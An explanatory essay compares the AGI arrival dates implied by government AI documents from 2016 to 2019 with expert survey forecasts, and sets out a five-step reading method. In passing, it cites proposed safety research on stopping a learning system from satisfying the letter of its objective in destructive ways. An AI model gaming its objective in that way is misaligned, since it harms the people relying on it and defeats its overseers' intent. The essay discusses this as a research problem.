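# When governments expected advanced AI: the timelines implied by official documents since 2016, compared with expert forecasts

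## How a policy document implies a date, and how to compare it with forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Since 2016, many governments have published strategies, research plans, laws and parliamentary reports on AI, and researchers have repeatedly asked experts when AGI will arrive. Officials seldom name a year, but they choose how many years a plan covers, use phrases such as "decades away", set budgets and review dates, and decide whether to mention AGI at all. From those choices, a reader can often work out the earliest arrival that a document allows for. That date, or range of dates, is the document's implied timeline, and a reader can compare it with expert forecasts from the same year.

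The expected arrival date of AGI affects which policies are worth pursuing. A ministry that expects AGI within five years has more reason to write contingency plans now than one that expects it in fifty. Neither officials nor experts have a record of successful AGI forecasts, so a disagreement between them does not by itself show who was wrong.

### What the forecasts are about

The definition of AGI above follows, almost word for word, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by the US National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI differently in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organization RAND. They treat it as a family of related concepts, and in the report they use the term for systems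 that do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

Surveys need a more precise definition. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, and ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A companion question covers the full automation of labor, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern feasibility, so either milestone can be reached without anyone having built or bought the machines.

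The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116, even though the two milestones look nearly identical, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, though question wording may account for much of it. The choice of milestone determines whether a government's date looks early or late. A strategy that implied 2060 would be 13 years later than the experts' date for HLMI and 56 years earlier than their date for full automation. HLMI is the main yardstick here, partly because readers are most likely to have seen that figure. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two results, and six of those gave only HLMI.

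Capability also differs from its consequences. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capable system first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or security. These stages can be far apart. American factories, for example, saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after it was first adopted. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 could therefore both be right, and a labor ministry's date for disruption is not a date for AGI.

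### A forecast is a spread of probability

A careful forecaster gives an event a probability that rises over time, though newspapers tend to report a single year. The years when that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90% summarize the forecast reasonably well. Half of the ESPAI respondents answered in that form. In 2023 their median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years, which means a 10% chance by about 2028, a 50% chance by about 2043 and a 90% chance by about 2073.

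The other half received fixed years and gave probabilities. To combine everyone's answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves, which produced a 10% chance by 2027 and the 50% chance by 2047 already mentioned. Adamczewski points out that any such curve adds assumptions the respondents never made, and that the type they used has two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. This made little difference to the aggregate, but taking the median of the curves instead of the mean mattered more. He advises reporting at least two points on the curve, not the 50% year alone.

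Forecasts also vary widely between experts, and the median is just the middle answer. When Adamczewski pooled the questions on tasks and on occupations, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

Some forecasts also depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. Since 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same group of experts and superforecasters (people with accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The definition covers only non-physical work and requires a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at no more than five times the cost of human labor. But those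 years assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and that more than half the panel agrees it has. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance implied by the median year gives an unconditional probability of roughly 40% for AGI by 2050.

### Reading a document in five steps

1. Look for a stated date, or a phrase that amounts to one. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council endorsed what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was "at least decades" off. Two decades is the least that the plural allows, which gives 2036. The officials who signed the cover letter used the same span, calling broadly applicable machine intelligence "very unlikely" in the next 20 years. That is still a probability. It marks a date before which the authors saw little chance, and does not exclude an earlier arrival.

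2. Find the plan period, meaning the years that the strategy, budget or research plan covers. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) promised around €3 billion up to and including 2025. If nothing else in a document bears on timing, the end of the plan period is the earliest date it allows, and this is a weak bound. Planners who made no provision for AGI before 2025 may have expected it in 2026 or in 2080.

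3. Check which forecasts the authors cite. The American report of 2016 cited a survey in which half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040, and a footnote put the range of expert opinion at anything from 2030 to centuries away. Its authors thus knew of estimates earlier than their own. Where a document cites no forecast, it is hard to tell whether anybody looked for one.

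4. See whether the authors define general AI, put it off, or leave it out. The German Federal Government defined "strong" AI as systems that equal or exceed human intellectual capabilities, and then confined its strategy to "weak" AI, the use of particular methods on particular problems. So the drafters had the idea in view and set it aside. A strategy that never mentions it gives a reader less to work with.

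5. Ask what the budget, duties and review dates presuppose. Germany planned to develop its strategy further at the beginning of 2020, little more than a year after publication, which makes the money promised to 2025 look less like a seven-year view of the technology. In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the deadlines: April 1, 2026 for the committee and January 31, 2027 for its report to Congress. The legal-affairs site Lawfare describes the committee's work as forecasting AI development and planning for advanced systems such as AGI. Congress named no year for AGI, but the duty would be an odd one to impose if legislators thought it a matter for the 2070s.

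Budgets are weaker evidence of a policy document's implied date than the duties it imposes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that investment in innovation continue regardless of beliefs about timelines, and that security measures respond to capabilities as they appear. On that view, a large research budget is consistent with either an early or a late date, so a trigger for emergency measures is stronger evidence. Where the five steps point to different years, an explicit statement in the document outweighs anything inferred from the plan period. If the conflict remains, the result is a range.

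### Why silence is weak evidence

Most of the documents in this comparison give no date for AGI. Sometimes this reflects a belief that AGI is far away, but officials without that belief also leave out dates. A missing date is therefore evidence of a long timeline only to the extent that officials who expect AGI late omit dates more often than others do.

Agnosticism about timing can also leave a document without a date. Sarma and colleagues decline to offer a timeline because, they say, precision would mislead. But they warn in the same report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years, so the missing date is not a sign of complacency. A date may also be missing because a document's mandate is narrow. A ministry responsible for helping small manufacturers adopt machine learning has no reason to discuss AGI, whatever its staff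 believe.

Governments also do not publish all their policy documents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. It excluded defense and national security because unpublished instruments are common there and outsiders cannot tell whether they exist. A government whose civilian strategy doesn't mention AGI may therefore discuss it at length in a classified assessment.

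Their procedure for recording an absence is a useful standard. They counted a provision as absent only after a researcher had searched every class of primary source for the jurisdiction and an outside expert could name nothing further. Otherwise, they marked the coverage as uncertain. They note that even a confirmed absence does not prove that the jurisdiction's law contains no such provision. Similarly, if one strategy gives no timeline for advanced AI, that is evidence about the strategy but much weaker evidence about the government that published it.

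Explicit statements also need careful reading. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, cautions that policy texts reveal intentions more reliably than implementation or social outcomes. The five steps show what officials were willing to put in writing, not what they privately expected or what their departments then did.

### Which documents carry most weight

Official documents differ in how firmly they commit a government. From most authority to least, the types compared here are laws, adopted strategies, research plans, committee reports, commissioned advice and speeches. A law has passed a legislature and can impose duties. An adopted strategy has government approval and directs ministries, as the German one did. Research plans steer public funding in one field. Committee reports, from parliaments or groups of agencies like the American council, mostly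 make recommendations, and governments are free to ignore advice they commission from outsiders. A speech may reflect the views of one official on one day. A draft of any of these ranks below the adopted version because it can be withdrawn, as South Africa's draft national AI policy was in April 2026.

More authoritative documents tend to be less explicit. Schwab and colleagues sorted instruments in a similar way, by legal force, and found only 22% of the relevant provisions in binding law. Five of the 20 binding instruments defined general-purpose AI, compared with nearly half of the guidance and strategy documents. They use "general-purpose AI" to mean the broad models already on the market, not AGI, but there is no obvious reason to expect binding law to define AGI more often. The clearest official statements about timing are therefore likely to come from documents with the least legal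 force, and a report that names a year should not be treated as a state's settled view.

### Two measures and an invented example

The first measure is the gap in years, which is the document's implied year minus the median expert forecast made at the same time. A positive gap means that officials expected AGI later than the median expert did. The second measure is the probability within the plan period, which is the chance that forecasters at the time gave to advanced AI arriving before the plan ends, or before the earliest date consistent with the document.

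Suppose a government adopts a ten-year plan in 2020, and a survey that year gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2045. If the probability rises in a straight line between those dates, it rises by two percentage points a year. The plan ends in 2030, five years after 2025, so the probability of HLMI within the plan period is 10% + (5 × 2%) = 20%.

The gap in years is close to useless when a plan doesn't mention AGI. The earliest date the plan allows is 2030 and the median forecast is 2045, so the gap is −15 years, but that doesn't mean the government expected AGI early. The probability is the better measure for such documents.

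If the planners had instead written that human-level AI was 25 years away, their date would be 2045, the same as the median expert's, and the gap would be zero. They would still have made no provision for something the experts gave a one-in-five chance of happening before the plan ends. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with the contingencies that defense planners prepare for, such as a war over Taiwan, where low odds do not excuse having no plan.

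The 20% year is a rough estimate read off a straight line between the median answers to the 10% and 50% questions. Those medians may come from different people, and the line may not match any respondent's view. In the published 2023 results for HLMI, a line from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047 reaches 20% in 2032, while the underlying curve, as Adamczewski tabulates it, reaches 20% in 2031. For full automation of labor, the line reaches 20% in about 2057 and the curve in 2051. Choices made earlier in the analysis have a much larger effect. When Adamczewski pooled the questions on HLMI and full automation of labor and took medians instead of means, the 20% year for the same survey moved to 2048.

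## 2016: the White House says general AI is at least decades away

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the US National Science and Technology Council's report of October 12, 2016, suits this method unusually well because it defines general AI, estimates how far off it is, cites forecasts and explains what the timing means for policy. Most governments avoid the subject. An interagency subcommittee wrote the report after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. It appeared about three months before the Obama administration left office.

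"At least decades" implies 2036 at the earliest, and nothing else in the report contradicts that reading. The report covers no fixed period, and only one of its 23 recommendations has a deadline (a follow-up study of automation and jobs, due by the end of the year). Whether 2036 was a reasonable date therefore depends on the forecasts available to the council and how it used them.

### How the council used the forecasts

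The council supported its claim of a consensus with a footnote that put expert estimates between 2030 and centuries away. The earliest estimate was only 14 years off, so at least some experts disagreed with the consensus.

In the rest of the footnote, the council warns against optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the pioneers of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Early predictions about machine translation were also far too optimistic. The council added that success at one narrow task is a poor guide to general ability. These are fair points, but all the examples are of forecasts that were too optimistic.

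The council knew of evidence that general AI might come sooner, but left it out of the footnote. In the report's main text, it wrote that the pace of progress since about 2010 had surprised experts. It cited an image-recognition contest in which the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with 5% for people. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which the council released alongside the report, listed games and recognition tasks at which machines had overtaken people, from chess in 1997 to Go in 2016, and noted that such milestones seemed to be coming faster.

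Later, in a passage on monitoring AI, the council cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It also cited a study of 95 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away. An official could reasonably discount early dates for general AI on that evidence, but the review's finding applies equally to the forecast in the council's cover letter that general AI was very unlikely within 20 years.

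The same passage cites the survey with the 2040 date. This older survey was the main one available, because the first ESPAI ran in 2016 but its results weren't published until 2017.

### The survey behind the 2040 date

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a questionnaire that the Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They asked each person for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

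Their HLMI is a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a looser definition than the one in the ESPAI surveys, which covers every task. "Most" and "typical" also make it easier to meet than the council's definition of general AI, although professions include manual ones and the council's definition covers only thinking. On balance, respondents probably had an easier milestone in mind than the council did.

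The table gives the median answers. The last column is an estimate of the chance by 2036, based on a straight line between the median years for a 10% and a 50% chance.

| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 31% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 41% |
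| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 31% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 28% |
| All respondents | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 41% |

The 2040 date depends heavily on participants at the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that AI research should aim at general intelligence. The other three groups all had medians between 2048 and 2050. Unlike the AGI group, participants at the philosophers' conference were often critical of large claims about AI. For a government that wanted the view of established researchers, the most-cited authors were probably the best group, though only 29 of them answered.

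Response rates this low raise the risk that self-selection skewed the results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To check for skew, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for an answer, but only three replied, too few to settle the question. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues had, while the one from the philosophers' conference put the 50% year 55 years after that group's median.

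Some respondents ticked "never" instead of giving a year, and the averages exclude those answers. Seven people ticked "never" at the 50% mark, too few to move the median much, and 28 people (16.5%) did so at the 90% mark. The 16.5% figure may be the source of the council's statement that 80% of respondents believed human-level AI would eventually arrive, since the questionnaire did not ask that directly.

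The same paper also reports a poll that officials could have cited for a much later date. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, organizers asked participants when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 respondents, 41% said in more than 50 years, another 41% said never, and only 7% chose a date within 25 years. Although this milestone is harder than HLMI and the respondents were a different group, the contrast shows how much an "expert consensus" depended on who was asked and how the question was put.

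### The early chance that the council left out

The council's forecast fits the survey's median of 2040, which was 24 years away and therefore consistent with "at least decades". The earliest date the report allows is 2036, four years before the median, so the gap is recorded as −4 years.

For all respondents, however, the implied probability of HLMI before 2036 is about 41%. The line through their estimates rises from 10% in 2022 to 50% in 2040, or about 2.2 percentage points a year, so it gains about 31 points in the 14 years to 2036. Respondents answered in 2012 and 2013, and HLMI had not arrived by late 2016. If they had given those intervening years a probability of about 4%, the chance for the remaining period would be about 39%.

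The one survey the council quoted implied roughly a two-in-five chance of HLMI before the earliest date at which the council was willing to expect it. The council reported the survey's median but did not account for the chance that HLMI would arrive sooner. Officials often read a median this way, as if nothing will happen before that date.

There were reasonable grounds for going below 41%. The most-cited authors gave 28%, the council's definition was stricter than the survey's, and the record of AI prediction was poor. But if "very unlikely" means 10% or less, the council would have had to cut even the most-cited authors' figure by nearly two-thirds, and it did not explain why it went so low. It did call the survey's predictions "highly uncertain", but that uncertainty ought to widen the range of dates in both directions, including toward the present.

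The council may have relied more on what professional bodies told it. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control), reprints extracts from the responses to the request for comments. The AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that superhuman, broadly intelligent behavior was decades away and might never come. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for the field, wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligent AI. Both statements sound much like the council's, but they are about machines that far exceed people. The council was writing about machines that merely equal people, which would presumably arrive first.

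### "Almost exactly the same policies"

The council also wrote that fears about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because the right policies for the near and medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified. In either case, it said, the government should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

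The argument is logically valid. If the same policy is best whether the fears are right or wrong, an official can choose it without knowing which they are. But the conclusion depends on the premise that one policy is best in both cases.

Let *p* be the probability that the fears are justified, *B* the benefit, if they are, of taking a special precaution now instead of later, and *C* the extra burden of taking it now. The precaution is worth taking now when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. The council in effect claims that *B* is close to zero for every such precaution, so the value of *p* makes no difference. But *B* is close to zero only if the precaution can wait, which requires that officials will see general AI coming and then have enough time to act.

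Whether they will have enough time depends on when general AI arrives. In the same report, the council repeated researchers' observation that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If research on controlling advanced AI also takes 15 years, it would have to begin by 2021, well within the medium term, to be ready for general AI in 2036. To be ready by 2022, the year by which the survey's respondents gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving, it should have begun in 2007. The comparison is loose, since safety research might go faster or slower than commercial development, but it shows that an argument meant to make timing irrelevant works only for someone who already accepts a long timeline.

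Agreement on a list of policies also does not settle how much to spend on each. Federal agencies invested about $1.1 billion in unclassified AI research in 2015. The council asked for a steady increase in basic and long-term research, but did not say how much should go toward controlling advanced systems. An official who gave general AI a 40% chance by 2036 and one who gave it 4% could both have signed that recommendation and still disagreed about how much to spend.

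The submissions offer some support for the premise, since people who feared superintelligence and people who dismissed it asked for much of the same research. Bostrom, responding for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked for research on four problems, including how to supervise a learning system when feedback is scarce and how to stop it from satisfying the letter of its objective in destructive ways. Both of these appear in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that illustrates them with a cleaning robot and that the council quoted at length. The AAAI, despite its members' skepticism about superintelligence, told officials that research on safer and more robust AI was urgently needed.

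Andrew Critch of MIRI argued that researchers could not just build a superintelligent machine and see what happened, and should start on a theory for reasoning about such a machine before anyone ran it. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, asked for public funding so that the field could work on aligning AI with its users' values before serious problems occurred. Neither proposal is very urgent for a government that expects to deal only with narrow systems for decades.

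The clearest counterexample to the council's argument came after its report was published. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) argued that the public should have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. He also wanted the government to detect and analyze powerful AI systems around the world, with an effort similar to its work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such a program makes sense if AI is going to be as powerful as Hibbard expected and is a waste of money if it isn't, so it is the kind of policy that should not exist under the council's argument.

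Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, objected mainly that the officials had described too small an effect. They had noted that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, but he thought it was better compared to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He gave no year for general AI. He also suspected that the officials knew AI's effect would be larger and had understated it to avoid alarming the public. He offered no evidence for this, but if he was right, the report is a poor guide to what the officials privately expected.

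MIRI was much happier, and called the result "very promising". It welcomed the acknowledgment of risks from AI and the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities, and it quoted the "at least decades" passage without disputing it. MIRI was used to seeing the subject dismissed as science fiction, so it apparently valued serious discussion and support for research from the White House more than an earlier date.

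### Watching for milestones

Delaying precautions until there are warning signs requires someone to watch for those signs, so the report includes a section on monitoring. The council had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting close. Some suggested watching for single systems that handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that does routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others suggested watching for one method that replaces several specialized ones, or for progress on transfer learning, in which learning one task helps a program learn another faster. The council's example was a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

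It recommended that its AI subcommittee track such milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials, that the government watch for them in other countries, and that companies tell the government when one was likely to be reached soon. It also favored surveying experts often enough to measure changes of opinion, and running forecasting tournaments in which participants have money at stake. It warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

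The proposal didn't require any particular action when a milestone arrived, so a warning could reach senior officials without changing any policy. The repeated surveys appear in the discussion but not in any of the 23 recommendations, so no one was responsible for them. The subcommittee also had only three months before a new administration took over.

The monitoring duties are some evidence that the government was not certain general AI wouldn't arrive before 2036. If it had been certain, it would have had little reason to ask companies which milestones were likely soon.

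### The president, the research plan and the December report

Barack Obama gave a later date than the council did. In an interview with *Wired* the same month, which MIRI excerpted, he said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He did think it somewhat prudent to have benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was on the horizon. If people could see it coming over "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", he said, their children or grandchildren could work out what to do, though he added that it might never come.

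Three to five decades from 2016 is 2046 to 2066, which is 6 to 26 years later than the survey's median. Linear interpolation between the survey's 50% and 90% years gives about a 57% chance of HLMI by 2046. The figure for the most-cited authors is 44%. An interview is a weak statement of policy, and the president was plainly speaking off the cuff, but his remark shows the same reasoning as the council's report, with a longer timeline. It assumes there will be a warning early enough for a later generation to use.

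The research plan gives no date for general AI, and it has no end date of its own that would imply one. It assumes that AI will spread, that its effects on society will grow, and that industry will invest more in it while neglecting some important research, but it makes no assumption about general AI. It describes existing systems as "still far" from general AI, and places the field at the start of a possible third wave of research, aimed at systems that can explain themselves and generalize across tasks. It also lists general-purpose AI among the subjects that the government should fund, with payoffs to come "in 5 years, 10 years, or more". The plan shows that the government wanted to help bring about general AI but treated its arrival as too remote to plan for.

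In December, ten weeks after the council's report, the Executive Office of the President published the promised study of jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). Its cover letter repeats the sentence about the next 20 years almost word for word, but calls AI that matches people across the board in that time "unlikely" instead of "very unlikely", the wording used in October. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed both letters, and neither letter explains the wording. Three more officials signed the second one, so the change may be just an edit. Still, it brought the government closer to the survey, since any probability below 50%, including 28% and 41%, counts as unlikely.

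In the December report, officials also treated AI's capabilities and its consequences as separate questions. They used estimates that 9% to 47% of jobs were under threat over the next decade or two. The 47% estimate comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who asked experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace. The 9% estimate comes from OECD researchers, who pointed out that machines automate tasks and that most occupations mix different kinds of tasks. The White House economists estimated that automated vehicles alone could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs.

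The Executive Office of the President used those numbers to support detailed proposals on retraining, unemployment insurance and wage insurance, as a response to partial automation within 20 years. It discussed the possibility that machines might do most human work in a two-page box titled "The End of Work?". There it wrote that society might then need some way other than wages to distribute resources, but it called the scenario speculative and gave it neither a date nor a probability.

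### The House of Commons committee

Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on October 12, 2016, the date on the White House report. The committee had opened its inquiry after the government was unable to provide a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It described existing AI as narrow and wrote that there was continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all. It cited no survey on either question, but quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake ever.

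The committee came closest to giving a date when it commented that some of AI's more transformational effects "might still be decades away". Those effects can come well after the technology itself, and "might" rules out very little. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, was no more specific in a press notice carried as Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), where she said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*. The committee's implied timeline is therefore open and has no defensible earliest year, so neither the gap in years nor the probability before a set date applies to it.

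The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee judged it too soon for sector-wide regulation, but it wanted scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. It reasoned that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to influence them, and that nobody can accurately predict how a technology will develop. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles for AI, advise the government and encourage public debate. The White House had used a long timeline to justify leaving superintelligence largely out of current policy, but the committee reached its similarly cautious position on regulation without committing itself to a timeline.

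## 2017–2019: the first national strategies

Between 2017 and 2019, governments began to publish AI strategies with budgets and targets. These strategies set more precise goals for industry than the 2016 documents had, but most included less about general AI. Surveys from the same period put the median forecast for HLMI at about 2060, two decades later than in the survey the White House had cited. The claim that general AI was decades away therefore had better survey support in 2019 than in 2016.

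### The European Parliament removes "a few decades"

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. A working group of Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had delivered a draft on May 31, 2016, according to the study *European civil law rules in robotics*. Mady Delvaux was the rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting the text and guiding it through Parliament.

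In one of the draft's recitals (the statements of reasoning that precede the requests), the European Parliament (2017) would have recognized a possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". According to the recital, if people did not prepare, this could challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps to ensure the survival of the species.

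The resolution adopted by the European Parliament (2017) places the possibility "in the long-term" and no longer includes the words about control and survival. Members passed it by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary of the vote, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017).

Delvaux seems to have changed the date herself. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists an amendment that replaces "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective". Its number, 64, places it in the committee's list of amendments 1 to 132 (European Parliament, *Amendment 1*, 2016), dated October 26, 2016.

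Despite the similar wording, the draft's "within a few decades" means nearly the opposite of the White House's "at least decades" from the same year, because it gives a latest date for arrival rather than an earliest one. If "a few" means three, the latest date was about 2046, and respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave HLMI a better than even chance by then. Delvaux's draft claimed only a possibility, so it was, if anything, cautious on the evidence available in May 2016.

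The phrase "in the long-term" in the adopted text could mean 2040 or 2200, so a reader can't justify assigning it an earliest year or calculate the gap between it and expert forecasts.

### The surveys move to about 2060

The first ESPAI ran from May 3 to June 28, 2016, and was under way when the working group delivered its draft. The results came out a year later in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). All 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 were invited, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey used the same strict definition of HLMI as the later ESPAI surveys.

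On average, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. A smaller group, asked instead about the full automation of labor, gave it a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2138.

Forecasts differed greatly depending on where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it within 74. For the two countries with the most respondents, China and the United States, the medians were 28 and 76 years, or 2044 and 2092. These figures are only rough guides to national opinion, since many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad. Still, Chinese and American officials who consulted researchers educated in their own countries could have heard dates almost 50 years apart.

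The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), published by AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives the raw medians. Respondents asked to name years gave 15 years for a 10% chance and 40 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave 1% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and only 30% within 40. The published date of 2061 averages over both groups.

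AI Impacts also noted that earlier surveys had put the 50% year between 2035 and 2050, and gave the stricter definition of HLMI as one reason for the later date. This is plausible, but other factors must have contributed too. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, used a definition very close to Müller and Bostrom's looser one and surveyed a broader sample. Grace and colleagues report that its median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, still about 20 years later than 2040. Walsh pointed out that few of Müller and Bostrom's respondents were leading AI experts, and suspected that researchers who did not work on AGI would be more cautious. Much of the difference between the surveys therefore probably came from who answered.

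A survey from late 2019 produced almost the same date. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. Of the 524 who responded (20%), 289 gave usable forecasts of HLMI, which combined to a 50% chance by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues applied their aggregation method to the 2016 answers, the 2016 date became 2058. The two-year difference was not statistically significant.

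The agreement is slightly odd, because the 2019 milestone was easier and should therefore have an earlier date. It required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the 2016 definition covered every task and also required machines to be cheaper. Either researchers had become a little more cautious since 2016, or they pay limited attention to definitions. To check whether researchers had changed their minds, Zhang and colleagues asked people who had answered the original 2016 question to answer it again. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

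Over the same three years, researchers became more optimistic about particular tasks. They gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys, even though the 2019 survey asked the harder question of when someone would achieve a milestone publicly, not just when it would be feasible. The forecast year for a 50% chance of a machine-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. But a researcher's dates for such tasks had no detectable relation to that person's date for HLMI. Researchers had evidently noticed the progress in language processing but did not take it as a sign that machines would soon be able to do everything.

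Officials in this period could not have read the 2019 survey, which was published in 2022. But the ESPAI results were available from May 2017, two months before China issued its plan.

### China's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on July 20, 2017. An English version is available as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of four specialists in Chinese technology policy. The plan sets goals for three dates:

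| Year | Technical position | Core AI industry | Law and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms and rules in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | First system of AI laws, and a capability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | More complete laws, norms and policies |

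These are goals for China's rank and the size of its AI industry, not dates for general AI, and the plan cites no forecast of general AI in explaining its choice of years. For the first three of the five steps, the plan therefore provides only its end date, 2030.

China's State Council included several human-level abilities in its research program, while the German government restricted its strategy to "weak" AI. The State Council described "human-like intelligence" inspired by brain science as an area awaiting action. It wanted sensing that surpasses human abilities, machine learning that generalizes well, and brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning. Its most ambitious passage called for hybrid intelligence in which learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

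In that passage, "hybrid" means people and machines working together, and the associated research list specifies systems in which "the human is in the loop". The passage is therefore not a plan for AGI, and China could meet its goal without developing HLMI, which requires unaided machines. The State Council expected major breakthroughs in hybrid and brain-inspired intelligence by 2030 but did not specify how capable the resulting systems should be.

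The plan's passages on work are better evidence of official expectations. The plan predicted that cooperation between people and machines would become the usual way to produce goods and services. AI would increasingly take over repetitive and dangerous tasks, individual creativity would matter more, and there would be more high-quality, comfortable jobs. Anyone who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply by 2030 would be unlikely to write this. The plan's implied timeline is therefore after 2030, and the passages on work support that reading somewhat more firmly than the end date alone does.

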